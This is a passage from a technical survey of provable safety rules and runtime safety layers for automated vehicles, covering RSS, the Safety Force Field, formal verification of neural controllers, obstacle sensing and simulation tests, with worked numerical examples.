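In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than this minimum. For the next ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a_r. It must then brake at b_r or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. A stopped follower must not set off while the gap is too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead. The follower starts at rest with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it closed. Otherwise, the gap eventually shrinks to the minimum. By definition, the follower then has just enough room to complete its response without contact, even if the leader brakes at b_f until it stops. Either the gap becomes safe while the follower is still moving, or the follower stops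 and waits until it is safe to set off. In both cases the gap is safe again and there has been no collision, so the same argument applies to the rest of the journey.

The car therefore never has to predict traffic beyond the time it needs to stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, formally requires the safety condition to use only present values, such as current speeds and the current gap. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses such a rule in the Simplex architecture, with the braking response as the simple controller. The system switches to this controller when the safety condition fails and switches back once the condition holds with some margin.

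When several cars are nearby, the follower calculates the acceleration limit that each one imposes and obeys the lowest, which works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with braking for the car ahead, and the proof would have to cover all the cars together.

On its web page about the rules, Mobileye states that the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped. This braking is preventive, unlike the late braking of AEB, and it can be very brief. In the 79 m example, slowing the follower from 30 to 29 m/s reduces the required gap to 71 m. So if the car has drifted 8 m too close behind a leader at steady speed, a quarter of a second of braking at 4 m/s² corrects the error. Passengers would still notice braking that firm, so an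 automated driver designed for comfort would keep somewhat more than the minimum gap and rarely trigger the rule.

### When the follower has the better brakes

The proof of the RSS formula requires b_r to be smaller than b_f, so the designer must assume weaker braking from the follower than from the leader. This condition does not appear in the formula. When it holds, the leader is always the slower car after the two speeds become equal, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Checking the gap at the start and at the end is therefore enough.

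If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the gap can be smallest while both vehicles are still moving. In the earlier example, the follower was travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², and the leader was travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s². The follower therefore needed an initial gap of 12.5 m, although their stopping distances differed by only 6.25 m.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found these cases while modelling the formula and added a second calculation for when the follower is faster at the end of the delay and brakes harder. This calculation adds the distance the follower gains during the delay to the distance it gains from then until the speeds are equal. If both cars are still moving at that point, the second distance is the square of the speed difference after the delay, divided by twice the difference in braking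 rates. The required gap is the larger of this total and the original result.

In the example above, a delay of 0.5 s with acceleration of 2 m/s² raises the required gap to 25.3 m under the original formula and 26.9 m under the corrected one, so the error is modest. The error matters more in another case from Koopman and colleagues, where both cars travel at 25 m/s. The follower can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the leader at no more than 0.3 g. The original formula gives a required gap of zero, and the corrected one gives 1.4 m.

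### Why a car can only promise not to cause a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no driving rule can exclude every collision. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other vehicles close on all four sides. If the vehicle ahead brakes and the one behind accelerates, the car in the middle cannot avoid a collision. A car could avoid being surrounded like this only by never using a road with more than two lanes, which they compare to staying in the car park.

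RSS therefore has a different goal, that the car should never cause a collision. It borrows from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Besides keeping a safe distance, a car must not cut in recklessly, must give way to a driver who wrongly takes the right of way, and must be careful where it cannot see. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so. Whoever failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation is responsible for the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly.

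The rules divide responsibility between drivers. When two cars meet head-on, both must brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. When a car cuts in too closely, the driver behind is not to blame for the small gap but must still try to widen it. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Mobileye expects that driver to brake moderately.

Mobileye concludes in the same document that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true only under RSS's definition of "cause", which a court may not accept. Mobileye also claims that the guarantee holds whatever other road users do. That claim is too strong because, according to the original paper, the proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_f.

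Suppose the leader hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly. A follower that keeps the 79 m gap and can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop, so it just avoids the wreck. A follower with the same brakes but the 19 m gap has less than 4 m left for braking after the delay and hits the wreck at 30 m/s. Both followers obeyed RSS, and neither would be the cause of a collision under the RSS definition. The assumption about the follower's own brakes therefore matters even in accidents that the proof does not cover.

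### Unavoidable collision states and passive safety

Robotics researchers instead looked for unavoidable collision states. A vehicle that never enters one always has a path that avoids a collision. Pek and Althoff note in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that identifying these states takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to consider every path the vehicle could take. Most methods fast enough to run during a drive therefore assume a single predicted path for each other road user. If that prediction is wrong, the classification may also be wrong.

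Pek and Althoff instead build a set of states that are certainly safe. They begin with a car stopped in its lane behind a stopped vehicle, where it can remain safe by staying still. They then add every state from which the car can reach a state already in the set without a collision, and repeat this step backwards in time. A planner that ends each planned path in this set always has a safe continuation, so checking a path of a few seconds guarantees safety with no time limit.

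Computing the whole set of safe states is slow, so Pek and Althoff's program computes a smaller one. It contains the states in which the car keeps a safe following distance, and those in which it has room to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of other road users. The guarantee does not cover collisions that others cause by breaking traffic rules, for example by cutting in at close range. It also depends on correct software and redundant hardware.

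Passive safety is a weaker property that roboticists use when they can assume very little about others. A robot is passively safe if it is always at rest by the time anything touches it. Proving this requires only a limit on how fast others can move, and the proof covers only the time until the robot stops. Passive safety protects people from being struck by a moving robot, but it doesn't stop them from walking into a stationary one. This is usually acceptable in a warehouse, and the separation distance for industrial robots is calculated in a similar way.

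On the road, passive safety requires far too much space. A car at 20 m/s on a dry road takes about 3.4 s and 38.6 m to stop. An oncoming car that held 20 m/s would cover another 67 m in that time, so the first car would have to start braking 106 m away. If both cars braked, 77 m would be enough. Traffic alongside is an even greater problem, because a vehicle in the next lane can swerve across long before the car could stop. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) reject passive safety because it would prevent a car from driving at speed on a congested motorway. Stopping there also gives little protection, because a stationary car is itself a hazard.

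### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nistér and colleagues developed the Safety Force Field at Nvidia as a check on any driving software. They give each road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking at least as hard as a fixed schedule while following the lane or holding its current steering. They then work out the car's claimed set, which is all the places it could occupy at each future moment if its braking stays between the schedule and the physical maximum.

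The only rule is that road users must start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² each need 28.6 m to stop, so both must start braking by the time they are 57 m apart. When one car follows another, only the follower has to act, because the leader's braking would not reduce the overlap.

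The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that all road users follow the rule but two claimed sets begin to overlap. Both road users must already have started their safety procedures. But a claimed set does not grow during the procedure, since braking only carries the car through places the set already contained. Two separate regions that do not grow cannot begin to overlap, which contradicts the assumption. Since cars stay inside their claimed sets, they cannot collide.

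This proves that a group of road users will not collide as long as all of them follow the rule. A single car that follows it is guaranteed only not to create or worsen an unsafe situation. The basic theory also leaves out response delay. Nistér and colleagues expect all road users to allow for their own delay, which at 20 m/s with a 0.5 s delay means starting to brake 10 m earlier.

RSS measures the gaps ahead and to the side separately and classifies a situation as dangerous only if both are too small. Nistér and colleagues point out that a car edging diagonally into a slow queue is often too close by both RSS measures, although drivers do this safely every day. The Safety Force Field can allow the manoeuvre because it calculates the two directions together. It can also cover pedestrians, by defining their safety procedure as running in any direction as fast as they can. This makes the car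 more cautious near them, but the proof does not rely on a pedestrian noticing the car.

### A machine-checked proof for a neural highway controller

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, especially when it concerns a system in which software decisions interact with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, checks every step of a proof. Loos, Platzer and Nistor used its underlying logic in 2011 to verify adaptive cruise control. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the prover to a highway car controlled by a neural network.

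Their model has two cars on one straight lane, and neither reverses or exceeds a common top speed. The other car may change its acceleration at any time, within fixed limits. The network's car makes decisions at irregular intervals of at most T seconds and can always brake at a guaranteed minimum rate. If the initial gap allows it to stop, the cars never collide, however long they drive. The proof leaves the delay, braking and speed limits as symbols, so it holds for any values that fit the stated constraints. One constraint is that the guaranteed braking rate is no greater than the other car's maximum, which rules out the mid-braking collisions that Koopman and colleagues found.

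Prebet and colleagues prove safety for a control envelope, a rule for which accelerations a controller may choose, rather than for a particular controller. If the car will still be moving at the next decision, their condition reduces to the RSS formula, with T as the delay and the proposed acceleration as a_r. With the earlier values of 30 m/s, a 0.5 s delay, and braking at 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, holding a steady speed requires a gap of 71 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 79 m. At 75 m, the network may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s².

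They used the envelope to derive a check that runs during the drive. One version replaces a forbidden action with braking, and another picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. In simulation, they had the network drive behind a car that braked hard, always starting from positions where a collision was avoidable. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the check and in none with either version.

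They also tried to verify the two networks themselves, so that no check would be needed, but both attempts failed. Prebet and colleagues had trained the second network with frequent emergency braking by other cars, and it completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes. The network was also far smaller than those in modern driving software, with only two layers of 16 neurons each.

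The theorem also depends on the vehicle behaving as the model does. In the simulator's original settings, the "brake" command only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. The researchers had to change the command before their result applied. They also found more than 200 simulated crashes even though the car braked as the proof required. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

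A separate theorem shows that when the other car is behind, the network's car avoids a collision by accelerating towards the top speed the two cars share. This goes further than RSS, which makes the follower responsible for the gap. It does not help when one vehicle is close in front and another close behind, because the network's car would have to brake for the first and accelerate away from the second.

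### What the proofs assume about other road users

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states that without assumptions about others, nobody can ensure future safety. The approaches differ mainly in which assumptions they choose.

| Approach | How far ahead the guarantee reaches | What other road users must do |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, single lane | No time limit | The leader brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse |
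| Pek and Althoff's safe states | No time limit | Keep to known acceleration limits and a top speed, keep safe distances, do not reverse, change lanes only into one with the same direction of travel, do not accelerate while someone overtakes |
| Passive safety | Until the robot has stopped | Stay below a maximum speed |
| Safety Force Field | As long as everyone complies | Start their safety procedures in time and brake no harder than the assumed maximum |
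| KeYmaera X highway proof | No time limit | Stay in lane, keep within limits on speed and acceleration, do not reverse |

A car also has to make assumptions about road users it cannot see. Pek and Althoff place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' view, so the car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. On a dry road with a delay of 0.5 s and a clear view of 20 m, the car can drive at up to 13.6 m/s. This limit does not account for hidden road users moving towards the car. If a cyclist could emerge at 5 m/s and keep riding towards it, the car could drive at no more than 9.3 m/s and still stop before contact.

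The Safety Force Field places imaginary moving road users at blind corners and behind parked cars, wherever someone could reasonably be, and limits their speed to a reasonable value. Where pedestrians have no obvious route, as on a residential street, Mobileye's version of RSS similarly covers all the paths they could take, within a limit on how sharply they can turn. Someone has to decide what is reasonable in each case, because a car designed to allow for a running child behind every parked vehicle would hardly move in town.

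IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this choice. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set the values. In the 79 m example, assuming that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 would reduce the required distance to 60 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because these determine what drivers may expect of each other.

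### The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets numerical requirements for one situation, a slower vehicle cutting in. Its TTC formula defines the result an automated lane keeping system must achieve, and the manufacturer chooses the method.

The test is much less cautious than RSS because it assumes that the intruding vehicle keeps its speed. For a car at 30 m/s and an intruder at 20 m/s, the formula gives a threshold of 1.18 s, or 11.8 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, so the car has a legal duty to avoid a collision from any greater distance. The RSS distance for the same two cars, with the same delay and braking and no acceleration during the delay, is 60.5 m. Almost all the difference arises because RSS allows for the intruder braking at 8 m/s² as soon as it is in the lane.

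The regulation's figure identifies the cut-ins that a car must be able to handle without a collision, while the RSS figure is the gap it should have in normal driving. After a cut-in at 20 m, a car using RSS would be in a dangerous situation caused by the intruder, and would have to brake until the gap was safe again. If the intruder braked hard in the meantime, a collision would be possible under either rule. Passing the regulation's test therefore shows that a car can handle a defined set of cut-ins, which is a weaker guarantee than the RSS theorem gives but easier to check on a test track.

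### Grip, slopes and the cost of caution

The RSS theorem holds if its inputs are correct, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car can know them. Their paper came from a joint project to check and improve RSS. One of them, Jack Weast, worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and supported the research. They raise practical difficulties that the original proof assumes its parameters will account for.

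Some of these problems affect both cars equally but still increase the required distance. In the 79 m example, a 5 per cent downhill slope raises it to about 93 m, because the same loss of deceleration adds more to the stopping distance of the car with weaker braking. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars, the required distance becomes 143 m.

Others affect only the follower. If its tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and a hard bend uses 6 m/s², only about 5.3 m/s² remains for braking. A follower still in the bend behind a leader that has reached the straight would then need 50 m, not 19 m. The cars may also have different grip on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader braking on a cleared wheel track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. An average grip value for the road would not show this difference.

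The leader's braking is uncertain too. Most cars cannot brake much above 1 g, but better tyres or brakes may raise the limit, and the follower cannot inspect them. A run of bad measurements is also always possible, however unlikely. Averaging many readings would reduce the risk, but a braking decision cannot wait for them. Koopman and colleagues conclude that a car in the real world cannot have a perfect proof of safety.

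Assuming the worst value for every input would restore the proof but require very long gaps between cars. In one calculation for two cars at 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and a leader that brakes at up to 1 g, the required gap is 40.5 m if the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more. If the follower might manage only 0.05 g, as on ice, the gap grows to 695 m. At that spacing, a lane of cars 5 m long would carry about 130 cars an hour.

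Less extreme assumptions also affect traffic. The next table shows the most that one lane can carry at 30 m/s if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the stated gap. The RSS rows use the same delay and acceleration as before.

| Rule | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, follower and leader both brake at 8 m/s² | 19 m | 4,500 |
| Two-second gap | 60 m | 1,660 |
| RSS, follower brakes at 4 m/s², leader at 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
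| RSS, follower brakes at 4 m/s², leader may stop dead | 135 m | 770 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that assuming a very high value for the leader's braking would make the model more reliable but prevent a normal flow of traffic. They also say that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. They do not explain how the car should determine which values apply, or what happens if conditions change during an emergency stop.

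Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may operate into many small sets, called micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry roads and another steep, icy ones. Engineers would prove that a distance is safe in the worst case within each set, and the car would select a set using its sensors, weather reports and maps. The car could also prepare for a change in conditions, for instance by slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather, and could test its brakes from time to time.

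This keeps the proof intact and confines the uncertainty to whether the car has selected the right set. Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, but it lets engineers study the selection separately and test each set's worst case on a track. If the car selects "dry" on a road with hidden ice, however, the proof does not protect it. Koopman and colleagues suggest that early vehicles could drive faster than 20 km/h only in conditions that engineers have analysed in detail, and stay below that speed in many others, because slower vehicles can stop quickly and are less likely to kill a pedestrian on impact.

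## Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

The proofs assume that the gap and the closing speed are known, but a vehicle has to measure both. It can do this without knowing what the obstacle is. It is harder to tell whether what it has detected is solid, is in its path, and will still be there when the vehicle arrives.

### Measuring range and closing speed

Radar measures distance by timing a radio signal's trip to an object and back. It also measures closing speed directly, through the Doppler effect, because an approaching object returns the signal at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. It doesn't depend on what the object is, so a lorry, a cow and a concrete block would each shift a 77 GHz car radar's signal by about 10.3 kHz at a closing speed of 20 m/s.

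Lidar times a laser pulse in the same way. Most lidars do not measure speed, so the layer has to calculate it by comparing scans. If each range may be wrong by 3 cm and the scans are 0.1 s apart, the calculated speed may be wrong by 0.6 m/s. Comparing scans 0.5 s apart reduces the error to 0.12 m/s, but a car at 20 m/s covers 10 m in that time.

*AevaScenes* (2026) is a dataset from a newer kind of lidar that measures the velocity of every point by its Doppler shift. Its developers want cars to detect obstacles 400 m away at 60 mph, which gives about 15 s of warning. Beyond about 150 m, however, an object returns fewer than ten points. A braking layer needs much less range, since a car at 60 mph with a half-second delay stops in about 65 m on a dry road and 103 m on a wet one, though it needs about 253 m on ice.

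A pair of cameras can measure distance from the shift in an object's position between the two images. The distance is fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the cameras and s the shift. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a spacing of 0.3 m, an object 30 m away shifts by 15 pixels. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the calculated distance by about 0.5 m at 30 m and 2 m at 60 m. The software must also find the same point in both images, which is difficult on a blank surface such as the side of a white trailer.

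A single camera can measure TTC without measuring distance. In a camera with focal length f, an object of width W at distance Z has an image width of fW/Z. If the object approaches at speed v, its image width grows at a rate of fWv/Z². Dividing the image width by its growth rate cancels f and W and leaves Z/v, which is the TTC.

Suppose the back of a van is 40 pixels wide in one image and 42 pixels wide 0.1 s later. Its width is growing by 20 pixels a second, so the TTC at the second image is 40/20, or 2 s. A van 40 m away and closing at 20 m/s would produce these images, but so would a toy van 2 m away and closing at 1 m/s. If the obstacle is stationary, the layer can multiply the TTC by the car's own speed to get the distance, and apply the stopping-distance test.

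This method is sensitive to small errors. If the camera software measures one pixel of growth instead of two, the TTC doubles to 4 s. The software also has to find the object's outline, which can widen without the object coming closer, as when a van turns or opens a door.

### Which objects are in the path

The simplest layer would monitor a strip as wide as the car, running straight ahead. If the car takes a bend with a radius of 100 m at 16 m/s, and a crash barrier runs 3 m outside its path, the barrier is about 25 m straight ahead. The car needs 26 m to stop on a dry road, so the layer would brake for the barrier even though the road is empty. It would also miss a stopped car 26 m along the bend, because the lane there is 3.4 m to one side of the strip's centre line.

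*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a corridor along the car's planned path, including around bends. The monitor receives the path from the main driving system and has its own lidar, mounted low on the front of a research vehicle. It calculates where the car's four corners will travel along the path and keeps only the lidar points between the outermost positions. The corridor is as long as the distance the car needs to react and brake.

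In simulation, the researchers placed a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of the corridor and varied the speed and the tightness of the turn. The monitor detected the obstacle and prevented a collision in every case when it used the corridor. It detected the obstacle too late when it used a parallelogram-shaped region instead, and often missed it when it used a simpler strip.

The monitor relies on the main system's plan, but it still brakes if that plan leads into a barrier, because the corridor then includes the barrier. The check fails if the car leaves the planned path, for example in a skid. Pan and colleagues also describe an earlier method that shapes the region from the steering angle and speed. It needs no plan and reduces false detections of guardrails, but just before a bend the wheels still point straight ahead, so the region does not follow the curve.

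The layer must also work out what the vehicle can pass under or drive over, so it has to measure heights from the road surface ahead. If the road descends at 5 per cent, its surface 50 m ahead of a lorry is 2.5 m lower, and a sign 5 m above that surface is only 2.5 m above the road under the lorry. A lorry that measured heights from its own level would brake for the sign, although it could pass safely beneath. If the road climbs at the same rate, the surface 50 m ahead is 2.5 m above the lorry's level and could register as an obstacle.

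*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reviews fixed lidar systems that select points above the road and group nearby ones into potential objects. One of them assumes nearly flat ground, which is reasonable at a single crossing, but a car has to estimate the shape of the road as it drives. Even with a good estimate, some cases are awkward, such as a steel plate over a trench, which reflects radar strongly but is only a few centimetres thick and can be driven over.

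An object in the path may also leave it in time. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s from the middle of a 2 m wide path will be clear in about 0.7 s. A car 20 m away at 10 m/s needs 12 m to stop, so the layer can delay braking for 0.8 s while it checks whether the pedestrian keeps walking. If the car is instead 30 m away at 15 m/s, the TTC is still 2 s, but the layer can delay braking for only 0.4 s. It must then either brake for someone who would probably have cleared the path or rely on a prediction that they will.

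Pan and colleagues' monitor predicts whether the object will still overlap the car's width when the car arrives. This prediction requires the object's velocity, which takes several scans to estimate. The monitor can therefore brake on position alone when an object has only just appeared.

### Why older radars discounted stationary objects

Older car radars measured range and closing speed well, but direction poorly and height hardly at all. If a radar can only locate an object to within 4 degrees, the uncertainty at 100 m is 7 m, or about two lanes. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a stopped vehicle 100 m ahead and a sign 5 m above it differ in range by about 13 cm and in closing speed by about 0.04 m/s. The radar could not reliably tell them apart, and there are far more signs, bridges and barriers than stopped vehicles.

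Moving traffic is easier to pick out because its closing speed differs from the car's own speed. Adaptive cruise control mainly had to follow moving traffic, so designers often discarded radar returns that closed at the car's own speed, or gave them less weight, unless the radar had already tracked the object while it was moving. This prevented many false activations, but it also meant that a car could drive at full speed into a stationary vehicle that its radar had detected.

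The problem is smaller at low speed because the layer doesn't need to brake until the object is close. At 10 m/s on a dry road the car needs 12 m to stop, and at that distance 4 degrees corresponds to 0.8 m, less than the width of a car.

With a second sensor, designers can keep the stationary returns and check them. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the radar locates an object and the camera only confirms that something is there. The system braked in all 33 sessions with a staged threat, but also in all three sessions without one. Because these samples are small, the miss rate could be as high as 9 per cent and the false activation rate in sessions without a staged threat could be as low as 37 per cent, each at 95 per cent confidence. The system also braked in 29 of 33 unstaged sessions. The researchers found a real obstacle in the corridor each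 time, but this does not show that the car needed to brake.

### Steam, spray and smoke

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that rain, fog and snow scatter laser pulses, which creates false points and shortens the lidar's range. Steam from a drain, exhaust on a cold morning and spray behind a lorry can have the same effect, and a dense plume may look like a solid surface. Radar passes through most of these, so a radar return from the same place suggests a solid object. But some solid objects, such as an empty cardboard box or a piece of foam, reflect radar weakly, so a layer that always required a return from both sensors would miss some of them.

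The layer can also wait to brake until an object has appeared in several scans in a row, as Pan and colleagues' monitor usually does. At ten scans a second, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 2 m during each extra scan. Waiting filters out brief noise such as raindrops, but not steam that hangs over a drain for minutes. The monitor also skips the wait if an object is already close and blocks enough of the corridor, so a dense plume just ahead could still trigger braking.

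A car can drive through heavy smoke, but the smoke may hide a stopped vehicle or a fire, so checking whether the obstacle is solid is not enough. A layer that filtered out the smoke would have to treat the space behind it as unknown. It could do this with Pek and Althoff's rule, which places an imaginary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' view.

### Missed obstacles and false activations

A layer that brakes on weaker evidence misses fewer obstacles but brakes unnecessarily more often. Real emergencies are so rare that even a tiny error rate can make most activations false.

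In this invented example, a fleet drives a million hours a year and meets 1,000 threats that require emergency braking. The layer checks for obstacles ten times a second, or 36 billion times a year. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the fleet makes 36,000 false emergency stops a year. Even if the layer brakes for 99 per cent of the real threats, fewer than 3 per cent of its emergency stops are justified. The table compares this setting with two stricter ones, also invented.

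| Setting | Threats missed | False activations | Justified share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 36,000 | 3% |
| Middle | 50 | 3,600 | 21% |
| Strict | 200 | 360 | 69% |

Changing from the sensitive to the middle setting prevents 810 false activations for each additional missed threat, while changing from the middle to the strict setting prevents only about 22. A developer who considers a missed threat as bad as 100 false activations should therefore choose the middle setting. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for autonomous racing cars, similarly says that with a middle threshold both kinds of error become rarer but can still occur.

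The ratio of false stops to correct ones is worse for a last-line layer because the learned controller already handles most threats. If the controller avoids 99 of every 100, only 10 of the 1,000 threats remain. At the middle setting, the layer would respond to nine or ten of these and still make 3,600 false stops. This is a strong reason to brake late, when many apparent threats have already passed.

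False stops can also cause collisions. In April 2024 a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind in San Francisco after the driving software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard, according to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### How far geometric detection now gets

In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned systems could find objects absent from their training data. They drove a car with a high-resolution lidar past chairs, a computer monitor and other objects on the road. Most of the objects were less than a metre tall and returned fewer than 50 points on average, out of about 100,000 in a scan. Even within 50 m, no system found more than about a quarter of the objects. The best average precision was 5 per cent, where a system would score 100 per cent if it ranked every point on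 an unexpected object above every ordinary point.

These scores exaggerate the difficulty for a braking layer, because the systems had to recognise that an object was unfamiliar. One system confidently labelled a chair as a vehicle, which the benchmark counts as a failure, but the layer could still brake in response to that label. Labelling the chair as road would be much worse, because the layer might then not brake.

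*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) raised the best score on the same test to 15 per cent. Its network learns the features of familiar classes and flags points that match none of them. But when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the points on unexpected objects, it also flags 34 per cent of the ordinary points. That is about 34,000 false detections in a scan of 100,000 points, far too many for a layer that brakes for any flagged point in its path.

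*LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a purely geometric method that does better on a related task and uses no training data. The program models the road as many small overlapping patches, discards those that stand out from their neighbours, and measures how far each lidar point lies above or below the resulting surface. On city roads, any point more than 5 cm from that surface counts as an obstacle. The program processes a scan in 57 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor.

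The results are F1 scores, which combine missed and false points and equal 1 when there are no errors. The method scores 0.966 on flat city roads, but this includes kerbs and pavements. It scores 0.676 for small raised objects in the middle of the road, across city and mining sites, and only 0.345 for holes. If misses and false points were equally common, 0.676 would mean the method missed about a third of the obstacle points and about a third of the points it flagged were road. Older ground-removal methods scored below 0.4 on the same raised objects.

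A layer can detect an object from only some of its points, so it may miss fewer objects than these scores suggest. The rate of false activations is harder to estimate because Ming and colleagues tested only scans that contained small obstacles. Their results don't show how often the method would flag something on an empty road.

Bansal and colleagues use geometry to guarantee that, under stated conditions, their lidar detector will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m (invented values), the obstacle must be at least 0.3 m tall at 10 m and 0.5 m tall at 30 m. On a dry road with a half-second delay, a car can stop within 30 m from at most 17 m/s, and within 10 m from at most 9 m/s. It could therefore drive at 17 m/s if the guarantee had to cover only obstacles at least 0.5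 m tall, but would have to slow to 9 m/s to cover those 0.3 m tall.

A braking layer still does not need to name the obstacle. A chair, a mattress and an overturned trailer require the same response if they are in the path and too tall to drive over. But the layer does need to interpret the scene enough to distinguish a manhole cover from a brick, and steam from the back of a lorry. In the data that Ming and colleagues used, manhole covers count as raised obstacles, so a layer that braked for every correctly detected obstacle would make emergency stops on ordinary streets.

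### Layers that are partly learned

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses learning for part of this task. Its safety case summary (Zoox, 2026) describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned trajectory and decide whether to intervene. According to an undated Zoox job advert, *Machine Learning Engineer*, the Collision Avoidance System runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw sensor data, so it need not wait for the main AI to recognise an object. It uses "a combination of geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" to detect near-collisions along the intended path, under tight limits on computing power.

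Neither text explains how the system combines the two kinds of algorithm, which determines what anyone can prove about the system. If either kind can trigger the brakes, the learned part can only add braking, so any guarantee for the geometric part still holds, but false activations increase. If both must agree, false activations decrease, but the layer does not brake for an obstacle that the network misses, so any guarantee depends on the network. Because real emergencies are rare, developers have a strong incentive to let the network veto braking. They could reduce the risk by giving it a narrow task, such as identifying steam, so that its errors matter only when it mistakes something solid for steam.

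Other designs also combine geometric and learned detection. The racing car in *HALO* groups lidar points into objects geometrically and runs a neural network and a radar detector alongside. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) instead keeps a separate geometric path with no AI as a fallback for scenes missing from the main system's training data.

Bansal and colleagues' safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection to help decide which obstacles matter. Safety standards normally forbid this. They argue that their guarantee still holds because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's results, so a fault in the learned obstacle detector cannot affect the lane boundaries. However, the two functions may use the same sensor data, so a dirty or dazzled camera could make both fail at once. The learned controller would then miss the obstacle, and the safety layer might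 place it outside the lane.

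## Simulation experiments with learned drivers

In simulation, researchers can run the same learned controller through the same traffic with and without a protective layer, count the crashes, and measure how much the layer reduces speed and comfort. Most of the layers they have tried do more than brake, so braking alone would have prevented only some of the crashes that these layers prevented.

### Crashes with and without a layer

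Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues tested a very simple safety layer in an early experiment, reported in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019). They trained two neural networks to follow another car on a simulated motorway, controlling only the accelerator and brake. The networks learned by imitating two hours of driving by the simulator's built-in driver, on dry roads and behind a car that never braked harder than 2 m/s². One network had three layers of 50 neurons. The other had a single layer of ten, because the researchers wanted to test the safety layer on an unsafe driver.

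The layer, called a safety cage, used TTC and time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's own speed. Headway covers close following at equal speeds, which TTC misses. When the two measures indicated too high a risk, the cage set a minimum amount of braking, and the car applied the cage's braking or the network's, whichever was harder.

The small network drove for ten hours without the cage and ten hours with it, on roads that ranged from dry to slippery. About once an hour, the car ahead braked at 3 to 6 m/s². Without the cage, the network crashed six times. In the examples the researchers describe, it began to slow and then accelerated into the car ahead. With the cage, it never crashed, and the cage acted for only 14.4 seconds in total. The larger network never triggered the cage.

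At one emergency an hour, each test includes only about ten. A cage that failed in a quarter of them would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finishing a test without a crash, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tackled the much harder task of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. Their learned planner imitated 300 hours of human driving. It received a map, the state of the traffic lights and a list of tracked road users, and produced a path with a speed at each point. A rule-based layer then checked the path against limits on acceleration and steering, traffic rules, and the predicted positions of other road users, including distance, TTC and headway. If the path failed, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane, including an emergency stop, and chose the acceptable one closest to the original.

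The researchers tested the system on 80 hours of recorded traffic, divided into 25-second scenes.

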